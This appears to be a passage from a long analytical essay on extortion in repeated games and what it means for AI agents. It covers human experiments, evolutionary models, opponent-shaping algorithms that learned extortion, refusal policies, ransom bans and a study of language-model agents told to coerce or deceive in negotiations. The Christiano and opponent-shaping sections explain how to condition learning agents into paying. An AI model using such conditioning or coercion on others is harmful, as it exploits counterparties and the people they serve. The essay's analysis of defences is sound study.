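Becks and Milinski ran an experiment with these figures, reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. They paired 102 biology students at Kiel, who played 49 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Fifteen pairs played without a bonus. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner, and both players knew which of them it was. In another 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus.

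| | No bonus | Bonus open to one player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate of cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per player per round, without bonus (cents) | 23.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

When only one player was eligible, ten of the 18 eligible players won the bonus. Two of the ineligible players also finished 10 per cent ahead, though they got nothing for it.

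Becks and Milinski tested whether extortioners reform by comparing how often they returned a partner's cooperation in the first 30 rounds and in the last 19. Extortioners who were the only player eligible for the bonus did so less often towards the end, and those who had to compete for it did not change. Partners' defections did reduce extortioners' earnings. Extortioners earned less from the game alone than the generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and only the €10 bonus put them ahead.

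The size of the bonus explains much of this. Spread over 49 rounds, it was worth 20.4 cents a round, slightly more than the 20 cents a player gained per round from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. A partner also had little chance of blocking it. If both players defected in every round except one, in which only one of them cooperated, the other would finish with €5.30 against €4.80, a lead of just over 10 per cent and enough to win the bonus. The partner's strongest means of pressure was probably constant defection, which would have put at risk a separate payment of €5 to each player that depended on the pair's joint earnings.

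Becks and Milinski found that extortioners "refuse to become disciplined", but they counted only players who finished at least 10 per cent ahead as extortioners. A player who softened under punishment would probably have lost that lead and not been counted. The experiment therefore shows that many extortioners can hold out when something outside the game rewards them for it, but it does not establish how many others gave way. Becks and Milinski also acknowledge that the behaviour only approximated extortion in the strict mathematical sense.

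Extortion damaged the players' reputations. After the game, everyone rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). When an extortioner was the only player eligible for the bonus, partners rated the extortioner 5.1 on average, while extortioners rated their partners 2.8. Generous players in the pairs without a bonus got 2.0. When both players were competing for the bonus, the ratings were close to neutral (3.5 for the extortioners and 3.8 for their partners), perhaps because each understood what the other was after. A bad rating had no consequences for an extortioner, because the players had to stay together.

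Developers could unintentionally give an agent the same incentive to hold out by training or ranking it on how far it outperforms the other side. No single target could easily remove that incentive.

### Long games and known machines

Extortioners can also hold out longer than their targets without any bonus. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 256 students played against either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program from the 2014 experiment. Games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only some students knew that their opponent was a computer. Each of the eight combinations had 32 students, so Wang and colleagues could separate the effect of game length from the effect of knowing the opponent was a computer.

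Extortion earned more than generosity in only one setting, the long game in which students knew they were playing a computer. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points a round, and the extortioners averaged 2.94 while the generous programs averaged 2.26. Students cooperated with the extortioner in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the extortioners averaged 3.13, more than steady mutual cooperation would have earned them.

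Neither a long game nor knowing that the opponent was a computer was enough alone for extortion to outscore generosity. In short games against a known computer, extortionate and generous programs scored about the same. When students did not know they were playing a computer, the generous programs scored higher, and their advantage was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing about the computer also showed no clear rise in cooperation with the extortioner. These results count against the view that students in the 2014 experiment resisted only because they had too little time to learn.

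A long relationship can therefore help either side. The target has more time to recover what it loses by punishing, but an extortioner can also profit for longer from a target that has stopped resisting. Which effect is larger seems to depend on what the target believes about its opponent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person, but they leave open whether people would treat a human with an equally fixed strategy the same way. AI agents will often know that they are dealing with software, so their situation is closer to the one in which extortion won. But an agent that runs on a language model may well respond to resistance, so a target should not assume that punishment won't work on software.

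### What a target can see of its partner's record

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are in the same position, so neither has an obvious claim to a larger share, and extortionate strategies are hard to discover by trial and error. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, removed both obstacles by using a trust game. A truster and a trustee choose at the same time whether to cooperate. The truster earns most by cooperating if the trustee cooperates more than a quarter of the time, and by defecting otherwise. Mutual cooperation earns each player 4, the most a truster can earn. A trustee can earn more by sometimes defecting on a truster who cooperates.

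This unequal deal can last only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Suppose a trustee cooperates at random half the time. A truster who sees only the last move does best to cooperate whatever that move was, because the trustee is still as likely as not to cooperate in the next round. But the trustee would then earn more by always defecting, so the deal does not last. A truster who can see the trustee's rate of cooperation can refuse whenever it falls below a half. The deal is then stable, because the trustee does best to keep cooperating half the time.

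D'Arcangelo and colleagues tested this by giving participants a new partner every round. In one condition the truster saw how often the trustee had cooperated so far, and in the other the truster saw only the trustee's move in the previous round. Participants either chose a move each round or submitted a simple program to play for them.

| | Truster sees rate of cooperation | Truster sees last move |
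|---|---|---|
| Trustees | 29 | 27 |
| Earned more than 4, choosing each round | 34% | 0% |
| Earned more than 4, using programs | 59% | 0% |
| Median trustee payoff, choosing each round | 3.84 | 3.65 |
| Median trustee payoff, using programs | 4.14 | 3.80 |

No truster who could see the trustee's rate of cooperation insisted on full cooperation. The most common policy was to accept any rate of at least a half, and about a fifth of trusters accepted a quarter, which left them no better off than under mutual defection. When trusters could not see the rate, many trustees also tried to cooperate less than fully, but none of them gained by it.

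These results conflict with Becks and Milinski's conclusion that people extort only when they get something extra for winning, because no trustee was offered a bonus. The game put trustees in the stronger position, and the record let them build a reputation for being just cooperative enough. However, D'Arcangelo and colleagues define extortion more loosely. Their trustees cooperated at a fixed rate whatever the truster did, so they didn't penalize refusal, and many people would call that hard bargaining. The trusters also met a new trustee each time, so a truster who refused a bad deal bore the loss, while any improvement went to later trusters.

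The result still matters for agent marketplaces because many of them would probably publish average ratings. A seller's agent with a public reliability score of 75 per cent has the kind of record that made unequal deals stable in this experiment. Buyers' agents can counter this only by setting a higher threshold and keeping to it, even when that loses them some profitable deals.

### The side that adapts more slowly

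People in a laboratory have an hour or so to change their approach, while evolutionary simulations follow strategies over thousands of generations as successful ones spread and others die out. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) used such simulations in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* to study what happens when two groups play each other and one adapts faster.

One simulation modelled a host species and the microbes that live inside it, with 80 hosts and 25 microbes per host. They played a game in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 and its partner gains 3. All of them started by cooperating. When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting and neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved 500 times as fast as the hosts, they gained at first by defecting, but in the long run the hosts became extortioners and took more than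 90 per cent of the surplus.

The side that changes more slowly wins because the faster side adapts to it. Microbes that cooperate with an extortionate host reproduce most, so they soon make up the population. Once they cooperate unconditionally, the host could gain even more by always defecting, but that would destroy the cooperation it depends on. A slow-changing host does not change fast enough to make this mistake. Biologists call the slower side's advantage the Red King effect. The published graphs show one typical run for each rate, so we can't tell from them how large the difference in speed has to be.

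Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund mention buyers and sellers as another case of two groups that mostly deal with each other. A platform that changes its pricing policy once a year would be the slow side when dealing with buyers' agents that adjust every day. The buyers' agents could protect themselves by changing some of their policies just as slowly, such as a minimum standard that they do not revise after each deal.

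Extortioners do much worse when everybody belongs to the same population and learns from the same successes, because they keep meeting one another. Suppose a population of N players has one compliant player and N − 1 extortioners with a factor of χ. The compliant player earns a surplus of u from each partner. Each extortioner earns χu from the compliant player and nothing from the other extortioners, so it averages χu/(N − 1) per partner. The compliant player therefore earns more than each extortioner when N is greater than χ + 1. With a factor of 3, this happens in any population of more than four.

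Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen found that extortioners can help cooperation get started. Extortioners can spread among players who always defect because they earn just as much. Unlike those players, they reward newcomers who cooperate. When the researchers left extortioners out of their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

Generous strategies tend to replace extortioners, according to Stewart and Plotkin (2013) in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They worked out which zero-determinant strategies can resist any newcomer when success only weakly influences who gets copied. Such a strategy must be generous, with a slope below 1 but at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), where N is the population size. For a population of 100, the minimum is 0.51. The mild generous program from the 2014 experiment, with a slope of two thirds, meets this condition.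 The strong one, with a slope of one third, does not, because newcomers can exploit it at little loss to themselves while cooperating with their own kind.

Simulated populations of 100 that started with extortion moved to generosity. When players could use any strategy with a one-round memory, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the stable generous strategies as they would have by chance. A market in which many agents share a model and copy the same successful policies might resemble this single population, but only loosely, because real agents choose whom to deal with, and buyers and sellers rarely swap roles.

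### Why a learning agent pays without noticing

An AI agent can be the side that adapts quickly. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn more reward. *Implicit extortion* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how another party could exploit this. The manipulator does something harmful whenever the target fails to act as it wants, and the target learns that not complying goes badly.

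In Christiano's example, the manipulator demands $100 at a time and spends $500 to cause the target $150 of trouble whenever it refuses. Once the target has learned to pay, it refuses only when it is exploring, or trying another action to see what happens. If it explores one time in ten, the manipulator collects $900 from ten demands and spends $500 on one attack, for a profit of $400. In the earlier condition for a profitable attempt, y is 0.9, and the manipulator breaks even when y is 500/600, or about 0.83.

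Christiano also gives an approximate general rule that extortion is profitable if payment efficiency times destructive efficiency is greater than the rate of exploration. Payment efficiency is what the manipulator gains for each dollar the target gives up, and destructive efficiency is the harm the manipulator causes for each dollar it spends. The rule works best when exploration is rare and the demand is close in size to the harm. Here the product of the two efficiencies is 0.3, so even a rather wasteful attack is profitable.

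The manipulator's costs would be highest at the beginning, when the target hardly ever pays and the manipulator would have to attack all the time. It can avoid this by starting with rewards. It might return $20 for every $10 the target sends, then reduce the reward towards $10 as the habit forms, and introduce penalties only when the target pays regularly. A learner that compares the results of its actions treats gaining $10 the same as avoiding a $10 loss.

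An agent known for giving in to extortion attracts more of it, but a simple learner cannot easily discover this. The new threats come long after it gives in, over a longer period than it takes to adjust its behaviour, so it does not connect them with giving in. Planning ahead does not help if the agent's model of the world predicts only that refusing leads to harm. For instance, a company's agent might find that customers become angry whenever it changes a product, but have no way of telling that a rival is organising the complaints.

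One reader objected that this describes almost any learning, since people also carry umbrellas because they get wet without them. Christiano replied that rain falls however people respond, while a threatener acts only because it expects the target to change its behaviour. The distinction is right, but a learner that sees only its own rewards cannot make it. The learner would need evidence about why the harm occurs, such as whether the harm stops when the other party can no longer gain from it.

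Vindictiveness gives people some protection against extortion, and Christiano accepts that developers could build a similar tendency into an agent by changing its reward. But he sees no general remedy. He also does not consider implicit extortion an existential risk, because every agent can use it and it does not obviously give any of them a lasting advantage. The claim about lasting advantage seems too optimistic if some agents can plan ahead much better than others. A reader made a similar objection, and Christiano replied that the problem was real but not specific to extortion.

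### Teaching programs to exploit other learners

Christiano's argument was mostly theoretical in 2018, but researchers have since trained programs that do what he described. These researchers study opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what the other player learns. The exploited player is usually a naive learner, which adjusts its strategy to get more reward but treats the other player as an unchanging part of its surroundings.

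Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first player's reward when the two players use strategies θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). An early shaping algorithm called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the opponent will make in its next learning step. Two naive learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that two LOLA players arrived at tit for tat, which surprised the researchers.

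LOLA requires a model of how its opponent learns, and it plans only a few steps ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with M-FOS, which treats a series of repeated games as one larger game. In each step of the larger game, M-FOS chooses a strategy for a whole repeated game, the two sides play, and the opponent then updates its strategy. M-FOS learns to maximise its total reward over 100 of these updates, so it can accept early losses that shift the opponent's strategy in its favour.

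M-FOS discovered zero-determinant extortion when playing the prisoner's dilemma against naive learners, without being given the formula. It also learned to exploit LOLA. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) extended the approach to longer games and to the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. It again found extortion-like policies.

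Shaping how another agent learns can require memory of earlier play. In a repeated version of matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a program with this memory averaged 0.9 against its opponent's −0.9, while a program that saw only the last step scored close to zero. An agent might therefore limit how well strangers can shape it by making its learning harder to follow, though neither study tested this as a defence.

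Shapers that have learned to exploit naive learners can still come to cooperate with each other. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS players, and the pairs reached mutual cooperation.

### Extortioners that end up cooperating

M-FOS needs a sharp division between players that learn quickly and players that learn how to influence them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without it. Their agents are neural networks that read the whole history of the current game before each move, so they can adapt within a game without changing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it too.

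Each agent played games of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against simple players with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agent had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, PPI, trains a network to predict how the game will continue and then favours the moves with the best predicted results. Both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents in runs with ten random starting points.

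Two ablations (repeat runs with one ingredient removed) ended in mutual defection. In the first, the researchers told the agents at the start what kind of partner they faced. In the second, they removed the simple players, so the agents trained only against each other. Agents apparently need both varied partners and some uncertainty about them, because otherwise they have no reason to learn to adapt during a game.

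Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against the simple players only. It learned to recognise a partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making unequal cooperation its best reply.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within games, and further training then reinforced the change.

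In the third stage, each agent is both an extortioner and a target, and as a target it adapts to its partner's pressure by cooperating more. Two zero-determinant extortioners, by contrast, hold each other down to mutual defection because their strategies never change. In the second stage, an agent that changed its strategy only between games extorted one that adapted from round to round, much as the hosts extorted the fast-evolving microbes.

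This makes the result less reassuring than the final outcome suggests. Companies typically deploy a language model with frozen weights and rely on it to adapt to each conversation, which puts it in the same position as the target in the second stage. Another party could learn to extort such a model by practising against it many times. Mutual pressure produces cooperation only if the other party also responds to pressure, and a deployed agent has no guarantee that it will.

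The evidence also comes from small networks with only two moves. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large models, but they did not test any. Even in the small game, the third stage was unreliable with A2C. Its agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. The A2C extortioner had also earned about 1.25 a round from its frozen target, compared with 0.9 for the PPI extortioner, where mutual cooperation is worth 1. The A2C extortioner played irregularly, which suggests that it had found weaknesses specific to that opponent.

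## Refusing to pay

Disciplining works only on an extortioner that the target will meet again. Many explicit threats come from strangers who make only one demand, which the target has to pay or refuse. If extortioners expected every target to refuse, they would have little reason to threaten anyone. But once an extortioner has made a threat, paying is often less bad for the target than suffering the harm, so a target that planned to refuse may pay after all.

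### The threat as a game tree

In the game between the shop and its rival, the demand is 10, and an attack costs the rival 4 and the shop 15. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. If the shop has refused, the rival does better to drop the threat than to spend 4 on an attack. The shop can foresee this, so it refuses, and the rival gains nothing by making the threat.

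Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, treats this as the usual difficulty with threats. Carrying out a threat harms the threatener or is irrational, so the threatener has to make it plausible in some other way. Ellsberg lists four ways: threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit they lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

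A threat can work even if the rival might not carry it out. If the rival will attack with probability p, refusing costs the shop 15 × p on average and paying costs 10, so the shop does better to pay when p is above two thirds. If the harm were 100 instead of 15, the shop would do better to pay when p is above 10 per cent.

In Selten's (1976) *A simple game model of kidnapping*, a kidnapper demands D, the family offers C, which may be less, and the kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates the game and shows that killing never benefits the kidnapper, who would lose the ransom and, if caught, face a punishment at least as bad as for releasing the hostage. The family pays only because the kidnapper might kill irrationally, with probability a(1 − C/D). This risk falls from a if the family offers nothing to zero if it offers the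 full demand.

Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies and q the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, in which case the family gets any ransom back. The kidnapper does best to ask for the most that the family will pay in full:

D = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − q)]

If W is 100, a is 0.25 and q is 0.2, the kidnapper's best demand is 25. The family offers less if the demand is larger, and nothing if it is above about 42. The kidnapper expects to gain 20 − 0.2X, where X is the punishment for a kidnapper caught after releasing the hostage, so X has to exceed 100 to deter the crime. If better policing raises q to 0.5, the best demand rises to 40 because the family is more likely to recover its money, but the kidnapper's expected gain falls to 20 − 0.5X.

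If the family were unable to pay, the kidnapper would expect a loss whatever the demand, and a kidnapper who knew this would not take a hostage. After the kidnapping, though, a family that can pay will want to. Paying 25 costs it 20 on average, since it has a one-in-five chance of getting the money back. Offering nothing carries a one-in-four chance of losing 100, which is an average loss of 25.

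### Who commits first

Targets can make commitments too, and it matters which side commits first. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies players who commit one after another and can make their commitments conditional on what others do. In one example, both players get 2 if neither can commit. If one can commit to a reply that gives both 0 unless the other yields, the other yields and gets 1, while the threatener gets 3. The paper proves that in a two-player game, a player never does worse by making a conditional commitment first rather than second.

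The shop and its rival have four possible combinations:

| Who has committed | What happens | Rival | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The shop refuses, because the rival would back down | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival, to attack if refused | The shop pays | 10 | −10 |
| Only the shop, to refuse | The rival makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both | The shop refuses and the rival attacks | −4 | −15 |

The Alignment Forum post *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* describes blackmail as a game in which the first player to commit wins, but both lose if both commit.

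In the last row, the shop loses 5 more than it would by paying, and it can recover this only by avoiding later threats. Suppose that paying would attract an average of m further demands of 10 each, and that refusing would attract none. Paying then costs 10 + 10m and refusing costs 15, so refusing is cheaper if m is above one half. With a harm of 500, m would have to be above 49. Much of the benefit from deterrence goes to other shops, and a target that counts only its own losses will ignore that part.

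*To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) applies similar reasoning to governments that pledge never to negotiate with terrorists. The pledge prevents hostage-taking only if the terrorists believe it and want only the concession. Terrorists who also want publicity may take hostages anyway, and those who expect the government to give in over a sufficiently valuable hostage have good reason to take one.

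### How an AI agent could bind itself

The easiest way for an agent to signal that it won't pay is to publish a policy of refusal. Agents that would pay can publish the same policy just as easily, so an extortioner may ignore it unless the agent has a record of refusing.

Code that others can inspect is better evidence. Harrenstein and colleagues point out that a software agent that nobody can reprogram on the fly is in effect committed to its specification. An extortioner that reads the code could confirm that no demand leads to payment. Confirming this is hard, because no general method can decide whether two programs make the same commitment. A language model's choices also depend on billions of weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. A short, separate program that controls the agent's payments would be much easier to check, though the extortioner would still need proof that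 the agent runs it.

Another option is to take away the agent's authority to pay. The principal could give the agent an account that pays only a list of approved suppliers, so that threatening the agent cannot extract money from it. The extortioner can still threaten the principal, who can change the list. The agent may also be able to concede something other than money, such as confidential data or a bad price, which a restricted account would not prevent.

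A target can also use Ellsberg's second method and put up a deposit that it forfeits if it pays. If the shop's deposit is more than 5, refusing is its best reply even to a rival that is certain to attack. The deposit has to grow with the harm, and for a harm of 500 it would have to be more than 490.

These measures deter only extortioners that know about them. An agent that has secretly lost its authority to pay will receive the same threats as before and suffer the threatened harm each time.

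### Paying some of the time

Some writers on decision theory propose a less rigid rule, under which the target gives in at random, but too rarely for the threat to be profitable. Without enforcement, the target must give in less often than the extortioner's break-even rate, c/(c + d), which is about 29 per cent for the shop's rival. If the shop pays 28 per cent of the time, the rival's expected gain is 0.28 × 10 − 0.72 × 4 = −0.08. If the rival still attacks after every refusal, the shop loses 13.6 on average, instead of the 15 it would lose by always refusing. The saving is larger when the harm is severe. For example, with a harm of 500, the average loss falls from 500 to about 363.

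The probability of paying has to depend on the size of the demand. A shop that paid 28 per cent of the time whatever the amount would invite a demand for 20, which has an expected gain of 2.72 for the extorter. The next table gives the limit in several cases.

| Demand | Cost of carrying out the threat | Target must pay less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 20 | 4 | 17% |
| 40 | 4 | 9% |
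| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | Never pay |
| 10 | 4, plus a 10% chance of a sanction of 50 | 64% |

The last row suggests that a target can give in more often when extortioners also face sanctions. The two rows before it are less encouraging for AI agents. An automated extortioner may lose almost nothing by sending junk orders or leaking a file, and a bluffer loses nothing because it never carries out its threat. Against either, the rule is close to always refusing. A target that does not know how much the extortioner would lose by carrying out its threat has to assume that the loss would be small.

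The target must also treat repeated demands as a single demand. If it makes a new random choice each time the rival repeats the threat, three requests raise the chance of payment from 28 to 63 per cent before the rival has spent anything on an attack. The rule only partly solves the problem of keeping to a policy, because a target that draws "refuse" can still avoid a loss of 15 by paying 10. It needs to be bound to its policy in the same ways as a target that always refuses. Extortioners need to see its code or a long record of its decisions, because a single refusal looks the same whether the target pays 28 per cent of the time or 60.

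### Where refusal can fail

An extortioner may have committed to its threat before it learned the target's policy. Supporters of refusal reply that the target should refuse regardless of who committed first, because yielding to early commitments encourages extortioners to commit early. But an extortioner can use the same reasoning to ignore the target's policy, in order to encourage targets to yield, so logic alone does not decide who gives way. The extortioner can safely avoid the conflict by making no threat. If it commits without knowing whom it will meet, it has to attack every target that refuses, even though attacking leaves it worse off.

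Committing first is also less clearly an advantage with more than two players. Harrenstein and colleagues give a three-player example in which two of the players, A and B, have identical interests. Both get 1 if A commits first, but 2 if B commits first and A commits last. In a market with many agents, an agent may therefore gain less from racing to commit than the two-player result suggests.

A second problem is that extortioners may mistake refusers for payers. If 60 per cent of targets always pay and the rest never do, an extortioner that cannot tell them apart gains 4.4 from each threat on average and threatens everyone. The refusers then suffer the threatened harm without deterring extortion. Agents built on the same model are particularly vulnerable to this problem.

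Targets can also mistake a warning for extortion. A tenant who does this when warned of eviction will probably lose the flat. The landlord evicts to find a tenant who pays, and would do so even if the warning had no effect on anyone, whereas an extortioner loses by carrying out its threat. An agent that refuses to pay under threat needs to tell the two apart, which is hard if it can't see what the other side would lose by following through.

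The hardest objection in practice is that refusing to pay can harm third parties. A family that refuses a ransom puts the hostage at risk, and a hospital that refuses one may endanger its patients. An AI agent ordered never to pay might save its principal 10 while the principal's customers lose 500. The principal could make an exception for threats to life, but extortioners who learned of it would have a reason to threaten lives.

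### Bans on paying ransoms

A ban on paying extortionists can help a target stick to a refusal that it would otherwise abandon. It can also make targets consider how their refusals help deter extortion of others.

Under an Italian law passed in 1991, magistrates freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close relatives to stop the family from raising a ransom. The freeze resembles the restricted account for an AI agent, and in Selten's model it would hold the family's offer close to zero. Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy during the 1990s, but by 1991 it had already fallen a long way from its peak in the late 1970s. Policing had changed, and organised crime had turned to the drug trade. The law also gave families who hoped to pay in secret a reason not to call the police, which would reduce the number of recorded kidnappings even if the true number stayed the same. Comparing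 the years before and after the law therefore cannot show how many kidnappings it prevented.

Policies of making no concessions to terrorists are just as hard to evaluate. Governments sometimes break them, as the United States did in 1985 and 1986 when it sold arms to Iran partly to free hostages in Lebanon. Secret payments make it hard to know which countries really refuse. Kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach, so the number of hostages from a country depends partly on how many of its citizens work in dangerous places.

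The United Kingdom is planning the largest current experiment in refusing to pay. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, would be banned from paying ransomware demands. The ban would also cover threats to publish stolen data where the victim's systems still work, and organisations that paid could face fines or other sanctions, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay, subject to new reporting duties, because the government considers a wider ban disproportionate.

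The UK's ban on ransomware payments was still a plan in early December. The government consulted on it from January to April 2025 and confirmed that July that it would go ahead, but the 2026 King's Speech did not mention it, as Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted. Ministers now intend to include it in the National Security Bill. The announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. The announcement also left out an earlier proposal that businesses outside the ban notify the government before paying.

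Of the consultation's respondents, 72 per cent supported the ban and 60 per cent expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covers, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. These are opinions about a policy that nobody had yet tried on this scale, though North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying since 2022, according to IT-Administrator's *UK*, and British government departments already refuse to pay.

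Many people in the field doubt that the ban will reduce attacks by much. The think tank RUSI held a workshop in early 2025 for 38 participants, including security chiefs, incident responders, insurers and officials. Some argued that most attackers are opportunists who do not single out the UK, which probably accounts for less than a tenth of victims worldwide (Help Net Security, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, 2026).

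A ban on payment that covers few victims may leave extortion profitable. Suppose that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that a ban stops payment by 5 per cent of victims, who would otherwise have paid at the same rate as the rest. If attackers choose targets without regard to the ban, the overall payment rate drops only to 28.5 per cent. The ban protects the organisations it covers better if attackers can recognise and avoid them, but the attackers may then target organisations that can still pay. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT expects this to happen, and adds that many public bodies already had policies against paying. If so, the ban would change their conduct less than its scope suggests.

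The ban could still be worthwhile if it led organisations to prepare better. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, told the BBC that it might do so, though she doubted it would stop the attacks unless it was much broader. Refusing to pay can also harm people who have no say in the decision, such as patients at a hospital that may take longer to restore its systems if it cannot pay. A modest fine will not stop the hospital from paying if it expects the outage to cost far more than the ransom. A large fine might, but it would penalise the victim a second time.

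Payments have fallen without the British ban. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that victims paid ransomware gangs about $820 million in 2025, Help Net Security reports. The total fell for the second year running, and fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Better backups, police action and falling trust in the gangs' promises could all have contributed. It is a coincidence that this rate is close to the 29 per cent in the shop example. An attacker that has already locked a victim's files may spend almost nothing by leaving them locked, so ransomware can remain profitable even if a much smaller share of victims pay.

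A convincing study of a ban on ransom payments would compare attacks on the organisations it covers with attacks on similar ones it does not cover, before and after it took effect. The results would still be difficult to interpret. If gangs moved from hospitals to private firms, attacks on the comparison group would rise, and the ban would seem to prevent more crime than it did. The British plan would also require larger businesses to report attacks, so the number of recorded attacks could rise even if the true number fell.

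### How language models respond to threats

Direct evidence on whether AI agents give in to other agents is still scarce. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. In some runs, the researchers told one agent to coerce the other and gave it a way to impose penalties. They tested 18 pairings of models and aimed for 100 runs of each.

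| Instruction to the first agent | Won its preferred time | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without any of these instructions, the first agent won its preferred time in only 2.7 per cent of runs. Coercion therefore produced many concessions, but the breakdowns cancelled out much of the gain. Smith and colleagues scored a preferred time as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5, and a costly time or no deal as 0. If the agent could otherwise have had an acceptable time in every run, it would gain 0.5 from each concession and lose 0.5 from each breakdown, so it would need to win in half of the runs to break even. It won in 53.5 per cent, just over that threshold. Results also varied widely across the 18 pairings, with coercion raising the first agent's score in nine and lowering it in seven.

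Most of the negotiations that broke down under coercion did so when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. It tended to offer a compromise, which the other agent turned down. This is milder than flat refusal, because the target still offers a fair deal and rejects only the unfair one. Negotiations also broke down in about a third of the persuasion runs, so the threats explain only part of the resistance.

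The coercion runs had a limit of eight turns instead of twelve, and some that ended without a deal might have reached one with more turns. The coercing agents were also following instructions, so a target's refusal could not discourage them from trying again in the next run. The experiment therefore measures how often these models conceded in one scheduling task, but not whether a reputation for refusing would have protected them. In the study's other settings, where one agent reviewed another's work, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception.

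## Refusing to interact

A target that resists extortion may keep dealing with the extortioner, or it may refuse to interact by ending the dealings or never starting them. Leaving works even if the extortioner never reforms, and it can harm the target less than a long standoff, but the target needs a better alternative.

### When leaving is worthwhile

A target's outside option is what it would get if it left its partner. If an extortioner has power over the target only through their dealings with each other, it cannot keep the target below its outside option for long, because the target will leave once it notices that it would do better elsewhere.

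A target that complies with the strong extortioner from the earlier sections gets 19.1 euro cents a round. Suppose a fair partner elsewhere would give it 30 cents a round, switching costs s cents, and n rounds remain. The target gains (30 − 19.1)n − s cents by leaving, so it should leave if s is below 10.9n. The switching cost includes finding and checking a new partner, moving data, and any business lost in the meantime.

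| Extortion factor | Target gets if it complies (cents a round) | Leave if switching costs less than this, 60 rounds left (cents) | Same, 10 rounds left (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.4 | 277 | 46 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 450 | 75 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 655 | 109 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 847 | 141 |

An extortioner that knows s can use the same calculation to work out how much it can take, because the target will stay for anything above 30 − s/n. If switching costs 300 cents and 60 rounds remain, the extortioner can hold the target at 25 cents a round and earn 33.3. With 30 rounds left, it can hold the target at 20 cents and earn 36.7. With 15 rounds left, the option of leaving no longer protects the target, since it could get the same 10 cents by staying and always defecting. A target that expects its terms to worsen should leave earlier than the table suggests, or insist at the start on terms that the other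 side cannot change.

The 30 cents elsewhere is also an estimate. If half of the available partners are fair and the rest extort just as hard, the target must switch twice on average to find a fair one, so the highest switching cost worth paying falls by half.

The threat of leaving can make an extortioner offer better terms, but only if it would struggle to replace the target. The psychology paper *To Punish or to Leave* contrasts two explanations of cooperation. In "partner control", people reward and punish their current partners. In "partner choice", they switch to better partners, and those who exploit others end up isolated. The threat of isolation does little to deter an extortioner that can easily find new targets.

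### When the target cannot leave

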